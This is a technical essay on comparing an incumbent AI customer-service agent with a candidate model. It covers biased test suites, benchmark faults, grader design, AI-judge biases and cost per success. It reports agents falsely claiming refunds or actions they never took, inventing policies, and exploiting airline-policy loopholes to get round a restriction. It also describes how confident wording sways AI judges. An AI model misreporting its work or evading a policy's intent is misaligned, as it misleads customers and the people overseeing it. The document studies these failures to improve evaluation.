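Both kinds of suite consist of tasks chosen by how the incumbent did on them, which biases any comparison between it and another model. Teams most often introduce this bias by collecting failures. Anthropic's guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, including those in the bug tracker and support queue. LangChain treats every error as an opportunity to write a test. Datadog's Barton says the labels that matter most are "the ones it fails". Collecting failures is sensible for improving one agent, but the resulting suite can make a replacement look far better than it is.

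Suppose the incumbent and the candidate are equally good. Each has its own weak spot, covering 10% of task types, where it passes 20% of tasks. Elsewhere it passes 95%. Each model's overall success rate is then:

> 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 95% = 87.5%

Suppose also that the two weak spots are unrelated and overlap only by chance. Out of 1,000 requests, the incumbent fails 125, and the engineers build a test suite from them. Eighty of the failures come from its weak spot and 45 from elsewhere. When the engineers rerun the incumbent on these tasks, it passes about 16 of the 80 and 43 of the 45, or 47% in all. The candidate passes 87.5%, as it would on any tasks chosen without regard to its own weak spot, so it scores about 40 points higher even though it is no better overall.

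The bias is larger when the models share fewer weaknesses. If both were weak on the same task types, both would score 47% and the comparison would be fair, but the candidate would score 92% if they had no weak types in common. A new version from the same developer probably shares more weaknesses with the incumbent than a competitor's model does, so a suite of failures may favour switching developers over upgrading.

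Researchers who build hard tests from a model's mistakes have known for years that such tests can be unfair to that model. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that if a model makes any errors at all, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered test questions against 18 models and found that the ranking of models could depend heavily on which one they used as the filter. In smaller experiments on tests that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

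*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a more recent case, involving legal multiple-choice questions that were meant to be unanswerable from the options alone. The items were filtered until Claude Haiku 4.5, shown only the options, got just 20.4% right. GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, got 51.5% of the same items right under the same condition.

The bias can be small when several models supply the failures, but a company that has only ever run one model has only that model's failures to draw on. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, selected items that members of a panel of models from five developers got wrong. The paper then compares how each developer's models scored on items chosen without that developer's panel member. Scores for OpenAI's and Google's models shifted by about one or two points. The paper judges these shifts immaterial but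 still advises caution about the scores of the panel models and their relatives.

Collecting the incumbent's successes produces the opposite bias, in the incumbent's favour. If the shop's engineers keep only the 875 requests that the incumbent passed, the incumbent passes 93.3% of them on a rerun, while the equally good candidate still passes 87.5%. A regression suite made of tasks that the incumbent has passed many times favours it slightly more. The suite can also include old failures that the incumbent now passes because engineers rewrote the instructions, and those instructions may not suit the candidate.

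The remedy is to sample at random from all requests, before anyone knows which ones the incumbent handled well. The engineers can still keep a suite of past failures, as long as they score it separately and don't use it to decide which model is better overall. If they know the incumbent's true failure rate, they can also combine random samples of its failures and its successes. In the example, giving the failures a weight of 12.5% and the successes 87.5% brings both models' scores back to 87.5%. But to find that rate, they have to grade a random sample anyway. They can't get it from complaints, because customers who get refunds they weren't owed seldom complain.

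### Running only part of the suite

A large random sample takes a long time to run. Meta has an analytics agent that answers data questions for tens of thousands of people a month, and one run of its 519-question test takes about three hours. Meta's developers rerun the test whenever they change the agent's prompts, tools or models. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) examined 574 past runs from 52 days to see how well part of the test could stand in for all of it. They set up each method on the earlier 287 runs and checked it on the later 287.

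One method picked questions at random. A second used a fixed subset covering the whole range of difficulty. To build it, She and Lin estimated each question's difficulty from past results with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

> Probability that a run passes a question = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They sorted the questions by difficulty, split the list into one group for each question they wanted, and took the question nearest the middle of each group. In a third method, adaptive testing, they chose each new question based on how the agent had done on the earlier ones. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, compared with a full run. The adaptive figures are for the best version, which accounts for several kinds of ability.

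| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Meta nevertheless adopted the fixed subsets. They need no extra software to choose questions during a run, and all the questions can run at the same time. Every run also contains the same questions, so developers can see exactly which answers changed. This is even more valuable when comparing two models, because adaptive testing could give the incumbent and the candidate different questions, which would prevent engineers from comparing them task by task.

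She and Lin also tried reusing old results. If the agent had nearly always passed or nearly always failed a question in the past week, they recorded the usual result without running it. When they ran about 39% of the questions, the error was 4.62 points. That error may be tolerable for a small update, but reusing results makes little sense when the model changes, because it credits the new model with the old one's results.

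It is less clear whether the fixed subsets remain accurate after a change of model. The 574 runs come from one agent under continual development, and She and Lin don't separate changes of model from smaller updates. But they also applied the same subsets to 299 runs of five other families of agents, with different harnesses, tools and model configurations. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, only slightly higher than for the original agent.

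But choosing between two agents is harder than estimating one agent's score. In one of the five families, the 200-question subset's ranking of runs correlated only about 0.5 with the full test's ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Random questions did better in that family, at 0.62. In another family, the subset reached 0.96. She and Lin didn't test how often a subset would lead to the wrong decision about a release. They recommend recalibrating after any material change to the model.

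Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found a similar limit on eight public benchmarks. Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents have passed, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to separate them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on most of the benchmarks and still ranked agents well, but predictions of their scores were much less reliable when the harness changed. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, about one in ten pairs of agents were ranked in the wrong order when the harness was new. An incumbent and its likely replacement are often close in ability, so the risk of misranking them is probably higher than for the average pair.

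Large jumps in capability can also make the chosen tasks outdated, and Ndzomga recommends a full run when one occurs. The method also drops the tasks that nearly every agent passes, which is a problem for a company replacing a model because those tasks would show whether the candidate breaks something that now works. The shop can use a subset for its weekly changes to the agent, but it should run both models on the whole suite before a replacement. At Meta's scale, that would take about six hours with the runs done one after the other, which is reasonable for a decision the company makes a few times a year. The number of tasks and repeated trials the comparison needs is a separate calculation.

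### What public benchmark scores are good for

The shop can't run its whole suite on every new model, but it can use public benchmarks to choose which models to test. The results are free, and a model that does badly on several tests of tool use and customer service is unlikely to be the best choice for handling refunds.

Public benchmarks are a poor basis for the final decision. Microsoft (2026) argues that models improve faster on benchmark-like tasks than on a team's own work, because developers train on public code and on the same formats as the benchmarks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) similarly argues that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. It adds that benchmarks can also underestimate models, since bringing out a model's full ability takes more time and money than most benchmarks allow.

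Some benchmark tasks are also faulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the coding problems that models often failed, which made up just over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks in the benchmark's successor, SWE-bench Pro, were broken, according to *The top scoring model is not always the best production choice*, an article by the AI consultancy deepsense.ai.

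Even a sound benchmark may rank models differently from the shop's own harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely different harnesses agree when ranking the same models, where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for a benchmark about reproducing research results and 0.15 for one about using websites, though the second figure is very uncertain. Jain reports that rankings from Cursor's own suite match the company's live measurements more closely than public rankings do. In August, the US standards agency NIST published a draft framework to help organisations build their own tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

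A few results on the actual work can improve the shortlist considerably. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the public scores of 27 new models from earlier models' scores and a handful of results for each new model. Those few results improved the predictions more than adding more earlier models did. The shop could pick three or four models from public scores, try each on a few dozen randomly chosen tasks, and run the full suite on the most promising. It should be slower to reject a cheap model for a middling public score, because handling refunds may require little of the ability that separates the top-scoring models.

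## What counts as a completed task and what it costs

The grader must measure success, and Premise 3 requires it to do so equally well for both models. A grader that passed every polite conversation would apply the same standard to both, but it would not show the shop whether either model had handled refunds correctly.

### Outcome, report and route

A grader can confuse three parts of a refund trial with one another: the outcome recorded in the shop's database, what the agent told the customer about that outcome, and the steps the agent took, such as checking the customer's identity before or after paying the refund.

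Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, public tests in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 τ²-bench trials, of which 1,730 failed. In nearly half of the airline and retail failures, the agent's closing message falsely claimed success, for example by reporting a refund that was missing from the database. These false claims occurred in 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, so a grader that relied on closing messages would miss a much larger share of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures.

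An agent can also reach the correct outcome while behaving badly along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check the passing trials for broken rules, invented policies or prices, claims of actions the agent never took, and ignored requests. Between 27% and 78% of the passing trials contained at least one such violation. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% to 61%, on outcomes alone, but fell behind, 16% to 27%, when any violation counted as a failure. This stricter score treats a slightly misstated rule as seriously as an unauthorised payment, so a shop would probably accept some of the trials that it counts as failures.

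In its guide, Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. The advice is sound for steps whose order doesn't matter to the shop, such as whether the agent looks up the order before or after asking what is wrong with the kettle. The shop does care that the agent checks the customer's identity, so the grader should still verify that step.

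### One refund, three kinds of grader

In the main example, the customer is owed $80 for the kettle. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, point out that a refund task includes duties that may not be written in its text, such as getting the customer's confirmation first and reporting back afterwards. Different graders are good at checking different parts of the task.

| Grader | What it checks well | What it could miss |
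|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the database and tool calls | One refund, $80, the right order, identity check first | A message that promises the money today when it takes five days |
| AI judge that reads the transcript | Whether the customer agreed and the explanation was accurate | A refund call that returned an error, followed by a confident "all done" |
| Person with the transcript and the database | Both of the above, and cases the policy doesn't cover | A wrong amount in the fortieth transcript of the afternoon |

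A check written in code costs little to run and gives the same answer every time, but it covers only what somebody thought to include. Zhang and colleagues tested the official checks for 146 τ²-bench tasks by running deliberately altered solutions through them. On 33 tasks, the check accepted at least one nearly correct solution, such as one missing a required step. On 24 others, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison, because the right outcome was no change. The original τ-bench had the same weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that quit immediately scored 38% on its airline tasks. The refund request for the shop's 45-day-old kettle is a task of this kind. An agent that crashes on the first turn refunds nothing, so the check must also confirm that the agent told the customer the refund was refused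 and why.

Coded checks can also reject good work, especially when an AI model wrote the checks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote checks for agents' tasks, and every model's checks were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. On tasks judged by the final state of a system, the checks accepted 27.7% of valid solutions on average. The shop's engineers could catch most such faults with the test cases that Zhang and colleagues used. Each check should accept a reference solution and a correct solution that looks different, and reject a nearly correct solution and an agent that does nothing.

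AI judges can handle wording that code can't, but they are easily fooled by a confident report. Advani asked five judge models to separate false claims of success from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may well do better. AI judges can also be inconsistent. The one that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when Zhang and colleagues gave it identical input twice.

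It makes sense to check results against the database wherever possible, regardless of what the agent claims in the transcript, and to use an AI judge only for what the database can't show. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each question and allowing it to answer "Unknown". People then grade a sample, and the engineers compare the judges' verdicts with theirs. The human graders need to see the database as well, or they too may believe a confident but false closing message from the agent.

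### The booking that failed the test

Results that nobody foresaw are the hardest to grade. In one τ²-bench task, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the passing answer is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy let any customer change cabin, and that customers in higher cabins could change flights. It upgraded the ticket, then changed the flight. This was graded as a failure, but Anthropic's guide calls it a better solution for the user, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it legitimate.

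The model's system card, a longer technical document from Anthropic, is more ambivalent, describing the manoeuvre as "a policy-compliant path to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one. Both accounts of the manoeuvre seem right. The customer got the flight by paying for an upgrade, but the model got around a restriction that the airline presumably wanted to enforce.

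How such trials are scored can decide a comparison between models. On the airline tasks as written, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the handling of loopholes and several other faults, Opus 4.5 led by about ten points, 87.8% to 77.4%. Anthropic makes both models and wrote the corrections, but it advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

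The shop could easily meet a case like this. Suppose its policy allows exchanges for 60 days and counts the 30-day refund period from the delivery of the replacement. The candidate exchanges the 45-day-old kettle for a new one, then refunds the new one. Whoever is responsible for the refund policy should decide whether this is a success, not the engineers, especially after they have seen which model it helps. If this is acceptable, the check must accept it from either model. If it isn't, the shop should clarify the policy and have both models attempt the task again. Clearer wording may be enough, since Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent every route to a change. But if the shop plans to leave its live policy unchanged, the failure should stand, because the candidate would do the same with real customers.

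### Why a stronger model exposes a test's faults

Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks have a grader that rejects every correct solution. A model that solves 60% of all tasks will be marked as failing 46, and about six of those will be correct solutions that the grader rejected. A model that solves 95% will be marked as failing 14 or 15, and nine or ten of those will be correct. An engineer reading the stronger model's failures on the same test will therefore find mostly grading errors.

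A model can also fail because it is more capable. A weaker model that never thinks of upgrading the ticket refuses the customer and passes. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched for faulty τ-bench airline tasks by looking for those that almost every agent failed and those that more capable agents failed more often. AI judges and then people read the transcripts, and the team concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Some contradicted the policy, some gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and others had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Dropping tasks that nearly every agent fails would raise the average even if the tasks were sound, so the evidence that they were faulty comes from the transcripts,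 not the higher score.

Faulty grading can also rank models in the wrong order. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions that models seemed to get wrong. On the PHYBench benchmark, the automatic grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because its reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 26.5% on PHYBench, the lowest of three models. After the corrections, it scored 90.2%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.6%.

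The new ranking is weak evidence of which model is better, since the top two are 0.3 points apart on 87 questions. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so removing the flawed ones would tend to help that model most. The shop would introduce the same bias by reading only the candidate's failures. Its engineers should read both models' failures and some of their passes, and should be slow to blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in its own graders, 24 of which rejected good work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

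### Passing a standard and winning a preference

So far, each grader has compared one result with a standard. A reader can instead judge which of the two models' results for the same task is better. This pairwise preference is often easier to give, and it may be the most practical measure for work such as a market report, where no database holds the right answer. But it doesn't show whether either result is good enough.

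Suppose each model completes 160 of the shop's 200 tasks. Readers always prefer a completed refund to a failed one. When the outcomes match, they choose the candidate 70% of the time because it writes warmer messages.

| Outcome | Tasks | Readers prefer the candidate | Readers prefer the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both complete the task | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| Neither completes it | 30 | 21 | 9 |
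| Only the candidate completes it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only the incumbent completes it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 136 | 64 |

The candidate wins 68% of the preferences but completes no more tasks than the incumbent. If five tasks were completed only by the candidate and fifteen only by the incumbent, the candidate would complete ten fewer tasks overall and still win 65.5% of the preferences.

The shop should therefore grade outcomes first, then ask for preferences on the 150 tasks that both models completed, where a warmer message is an advantage. On the 30 tasks that neither completed, the warmer message may promise a refund the customer will never get.

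### Reading blind and measuring agreement

People who know which result came from the new model may judge it by the model's reputation. In a blind comparison, the engineers remove the models' names, put each pair of results in random order and have at least two people judge it separately. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, used a similar procedure to recheck 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Two AI judges labelled all 150. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every case on which the AI judges had disagreed, without seeing the AI labels or each other's. The researchers settled remaining disagreements by majority vote. They found that 15.3% of the failures had been wrongly recorded, either because the grader had rejected an acceptable result or because the task was broken. They checked no recorded successes, so the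 study can't show how many of those were wrong.

The share of verdicts on which two graders agree is a misleading measure, because graders who pass most trials will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two readers each pass 80% of trials, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A low κ often means that the standard is vague, and the readers should discuss their disagreements and rewrite it. They may also share a mistake, so a high κ doesn't prove them right. The same calculation works for an AI judge and a person, preferably on trials that nobody used to write the judge's instructions.

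An AI judge's verdict often depends on the order in which it sees the two results. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) checked verdicts against reference answers and found that those that stayed the same after a swap were right 60–69% of the time, while those that changed were right 47–51% of the time, which is about chance.

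The size of the effect varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever text came second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly favoured either position. Grading against a written standard doesn't remove the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found similar effects from the order of items within the judge's instructions. The order matters less when one model is clearly better. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the stronger of two models won all ten reruns in either position. An incumbent and its likely replacement are often much closer than that, so the shop should run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the winner changes.

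Length and style also influence AI judges. When Advani gave them only lists of an agent's actions, they tended to judge the job finished if the list was longer, even if none of the actions had changed anything. Confident wording had a similar effect in customer-service transcripts. In a small test, Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which reversed roughly 20–25% of verdicts. Checking the database first corrects for this, but random order can't, because the message is just as confident in second place.

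### What each success costs

A model that completes more tasks can still cost too much to be worth using. The shop should measure the cost of a whole attempt rather than compare prices per token, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a coding benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens.

Suppose the incumbent costs $0.40 an attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while the candidate costs $0.60 and succeeds 84% of the time. The obvious measure is:

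> Cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate
>
> Incumbent: $0.40 / 0.80 = $0.50
>
> Candidate: $0.60 / 0.84 ≈ $0.71

The candidate looks over 40% more expensive. But when the agent fails, an employee has to sort out the refund, which takes $6 of staff time. With that included:

> Total cost per task = cost per attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure
>
> Incumbent: $0.40 + 0.20 × $6 = $1.60
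>
> Candidate: $0.60 + 0.16 × $6 = $1.56

Now the candidate is cheaper. Cost per success includes only the cost of the failed attempt, not any harm the failure causes. That suits a job that software can check and repeat until it works, provided that each attempt has the same chance of success. At an 80% success rate and $0.40 per attempt, such a job takes 1.25 attempts and costs $0.50 on average. But the shop can't simply retry after a customer has received the wrong amount.

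Cost per success can favour an agent that fails most of its tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of 50 τ-bench airline tasks for $180.49, and DeepSeek V3 completed 18% for $10.73. Opus 4.1 therefore cost $6.68 per success, while DeepSeek V3 cost $1.19. If each failure cost more than about $9.43, Opus 4.1 would be cheaper overall. These are old models on a test with many faulty tasks, so the figures only illustrate the arithmetic. The choice is simpler when success rates are equal. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* lists two 2025 models that both scored 56%, one for $11.36 and the other for $42.11.

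Tasks completed by breaking the rules shouldn't count as successes when calculating cost. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) divides the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of successes with no policy violation. If the candidate skipped the identity check in 4% of the shop's tasks but otherwise completed them, its success rate would fall from 84% to 80%. Even if each failure cost only $6, the candidate's total cost would rise to $1.80 per task.

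The time a model takes to complete a task also matters. In the trials by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 completed the most retail tasks but took about 124 seconds on each, compared with about 29 for the other two models. A delay that long may make a customer in a chat window give up, though a customer who asked by email probably won't notice it. The shop could set a time limit based on how long its customers will wait and count any slower trial as a failure. An average could hide the slowest trials, so the engineers should look at those separately.

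For the refund agent, total cost per task is the better basis for a decision, but small changes in the estimates would erase the candidate's four-cent lead. The lead disappears if the true improvement is three points instead of four, and whether 200 tasks are enough to distinguish the two is a question of sample size. It also disappears if the candidate's failures cost $6.25 each instead of $6, which could easily happen if more of them are false promises and fewer are honest handovers to staff. The candidate costs 20 cents more per attempt and prevents four failures in every hundred, so the shop pays $5 for each failure it avoids. The shop should estimate what a failure costs before running the test, because the candidate is worth the extra money only if that figure is above $5.

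## When an AI judge makes different mistakes about each model

Suppose the shop uses an AI judge for what its database can't show, such as whether the agent explained the policy accurately. Giving the judge the same instructions for both models doesn't ensure that it measures success equally well for both, which is the second half of premise 3. The candidate may write longer explanations than the incumbent or fail in less obvious ways, and either could change how often the judge is wrong.

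Some teams check their judge by having it regrade a fixed set of old transcripts that people have labelled. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) points out that this check can detect a change in the judge but not the judge's mistakes about a new model, since none of the old transcripts came from that model.

### How unequal mistakes distort a comparison

Two rates describe a judge that passes or fails each trial:

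> True acceptance rate (T) = share of successful trials that the judge accepts
>
> False acceptance rate (F) = share of failed trials that the judge accepts
>
> J = T − F

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts failures at the same rate as successes. If a model really succeeds in a share p of its trials, its judged success rate is T × p + F × (1 − p).

Suppose the incumbent succeeds 80% of the time and the candidate 84%, so the true difference, D, is +4 points. The judge accepts 90% of the incumbent's successes and 20% of its failures, so J, the difference between those two rates, is 0.7 and the incumbent's judged rate is 76%. If the judge had the same two error rates with the candidate, the candidate's judged rate would be 78.8%. The candidate would still lead, but by J × D, or 2.8 points, instead of 4.

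Now suppose that the judge accepts the candidate's good work 5 points less often, 85% of the time instead of 90%. The candidate's judged rate falls by 4.2 points to 74.6%, and it appears to be 1.4 points worse than the incumbent. In general:

> Judged difference = δ + J × D
>
> δ = (change in T × candidate's success rate) + (change in F × candidate's failure rate)

Here J is the judge's value for the incumbent, and each change is measured from the incumbent to the candidate. In the example, δ is −5 × 0.84 = −4.2 points and J × D is +2.8 points. They add up to −1.4 points.

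Running more tasks doesn't help, because using 20,000 tasks instead of 200 would only give the engineers a very precise estimate of −1.4. The judge gets the direction wrong whenever δ has the opposite sign to D and is larger in magnitude than J × D, so comparisons between models of similar quality are most at risk. In the example, a fall of about 3.3 points in T would erase the candidate's lead. F would have to fall by 17.5 points to do the same, because the candidate fails only 16% of its trials. Changes in F matter much more on harder work, where failures are common.

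### Twenty upgrades of coding agents

Li measured these errors on real upgrades. The main data are code changes, called patches, that 35 public agents wrote for 250 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All 35 agents use versions of the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. Automated tests had already graded every patch. Before collecting any verdicts on these patches, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions. Twelve were model upgrades, such as GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and the other eight changed the reasoning effort, the harness, both at once, or the variant of the model.

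Three judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) received each problem and patch but not the test results or the agent's name. An outage stopped a fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, after it had judged about 87% of the patches, so Li reports its results separately.

For the median agent, the Gemini and GPT-5 mini judges each accepted about 66% of failed patches, and the GPT-6 Sol judge accepted 40%. The rates also varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's.

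Li detected differential error in 32 of 60 comparisons, which covered three judges and 20 pairs. Differential error is a distortion like δ that occurs when the judge's error rates change between versions. When Li simulated judges whose mistakes depended only on the problem and on whether the patch worked, about 1% of comparisons showed such an error.

On average, the differential error added 6.8 points to the newer version's judged improvement. The shrinking effect of a low J removed about four, leaving the judged improvement 2.8 points too high. Because these two large errors partly cancelled, the judges' raw scores look more accurate than the judges were.

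Li then asked what a team would have decided in each case, using 95% confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values for the difference). In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed an improvement with an interval entirely above zero, but the test results did not. One of these upgrades was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the same model at high reasoning effort in a newer version of the harness. The tests showed a change of −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed 9.6, and both intervals excluded zero. All three judges' verdicts also showed a gain of 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, while the tests showed a gain of 4.0 points with an interval that included zero.

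These eight upgrades may still have been real improvements. In six of them, the newer version scored higher on the tests, but not by enough to be sure it was better. The judges missed three improvements that the tests established, but none of them confidently picked the worse version. Their decisions differed from the tests' in 18% of comparisons, compared with about 33% for the simulated judges, which would have missed more real improvements because nothing offset the shrinkage. So the main danger for a team upgrading a coding agent is too much confidence in the new version, which could lead the team to pay double for a gain that may not be real.

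### A judge that preferred the weaker agent

Li did find a confident mistake on τ-bench, the customer-service test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had each attempted 155 tasks four times, and all four judges assessed the conversations. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's, according to the database. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1, so a company that relied on this judge would have confidently chosen the worse agent.

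GPT-6 Sol accepted Claude's successful conversations 22.8 percentage points less often than GPT-4o's on the same tasks. One cause was a rule in the τ-bench policy that an agent must not message the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, averaging 7.4 violations per successful retail conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful retail conversations. The database check doesn't test for these violations, but GPT-6 Sol was instructed to check whether the agent had followed the policy. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations. It cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's, so other reasons must account for many of the rest.

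As with the upgraded airline ticket, whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on what the company counts as success. If the company does forbid such turns, the database check measures the wrong thing.

The other three judges made the opposite mistake, accepting Claude's failed conversations 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's. This exaggerated Claude's lead on the retail tasks to as much as 21.1 points. Li then combined the four judges, passing a conversation only if at least three accepted it. The errors mostly cancelled because the judges happened to err in different directions, and the retail result came within half a point of the database's. On the coding tasks, the judges mostly erred in the same direction, and a majority vote still left detectable differential error in 11 of the 20 pairs.

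### Stronger models' failures are harder to spot

On the coding tasks, judges were more likely to accept a failed patch from an agent that solved more problems, even when Li compared failed patches for the same problem. The correlation between an agent's success rate and this same-problem measure of false acceptance averaged 0.82 across the three judges, where 1 would mean that both ranked the agents identically. The measure was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. J fell as capability rose, so the judges had the most trouble telling good work from bad when it came from the most capable agents.

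Li later repeated the analysis with eight agents labelled as using a different harness, OpenHands, and found an average correlation of 0.94. These agents worked on the same 250 problems, so the result supports the finding for another harness but not for another kind of work. AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,106 web-browsing attempts labelled by experts, shows the same tendency, but it includes only four agents, so the pattern could be due to chance.

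*Variation in Verification* (2025) offers a likely explanation. It had models check other models' solutions, and nearly all of them were worse at catching errors by stronger models. Weaker models contradicted themselves and made other surface-level mistakes that a checker could notice. When a stronger model made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, the rest of its solution was consistent with that mistake and looked sound.

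A judge can also mark a stronger model down for being right. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that works out its own answer to each yes-or-no question and accepts a model's answer if the two match. If every model it grades gets right everything the judge does and more, the judge rejects each additional correct answer because it differs from the judge's own, and the best model comes last. The proof shows that a fixed judge can completely reverse a ranking, though real judges and models rarely fit this pattern exactly.

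The agent's closing message is another possible cause, since confident wording can sway an AI judge. Li tested this in a randomised experiment on 2,100 patches. Each judge saw every patch three times: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. If closing messages misled the judges, adding the agent's own should have made them accept more failed patches. It changed their acceptance rates by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points, none of them distinguishable from zero. An average increase of more than about 3.5 points is unlikely.

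This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Advani's finding that confident wording reversed verdicts on customer-service transcripts. Li's judges could examine the patch itself, and the message added little that they couldn't check. But hiding the message probably won't fix a customer-service judge, because Advani's judges also failed to tell false successes from real ones on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message. On τ²-bench, the judges were harsher on failures that the agent admitted than on false claims of success, so F can also change when the new model admits failure more or less often than the old one.

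### How good the test results are as a reference

Li treats the benchmark's test results as correct, but the tests reject some good patches and accept some bad ones. If the tests wrongly failed the strongest agents more often than the others, some of the judges' apparent false acceptances would be correct. To check, Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, a sample of 489 patches along with the official fix and the tests. Its verdict differed from the tests' on 23% of the failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, and on 49% of the passing patches that most had rejected.

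So the judges were right more often than the headline figures suggest. But GPT-5.5 disputed the failures of strong and weak agents about equally often, and adjusting for its verdicts hardly changed the link between capability and false acceptance. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the judges. Li prepared the same 489 patches for two people to review, but neither had labeled any when the paper appeared.

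The study has a single author, and its code and raw verdicts are not public, so nobody else can readily check the figures. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, also helped substantially with the design, analysis and writing. The judges couldn't run the code, and a judge able to run it might make fewer mistakes. However, several findings agree with work by other groups.

### Close pairs are where judges fail

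In the closest comparison, *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 customer-service agents on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. The agents were built from 14 models, at up to two settings each. The paper ranked them once by an AI judge's scores and once by the benchmark's own check, which relies mainly on the database. With Claude Opus 4.8 as judge, the two rankings correlated at 0.94.

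When two agents' true success rates differed by at least 10 points, the judge preferred the worse agent less than 1% of the time. It did so for 31% of pairs less than 10 points apart and 45% of pairs less than 5 points apart, which is barely better than chance. The database scores of such close agents are themselves uncertain by several points, so the judge was presumably right in some of the cases counted as errors. But a company replacing one good model with another is usually comparing a close pair.

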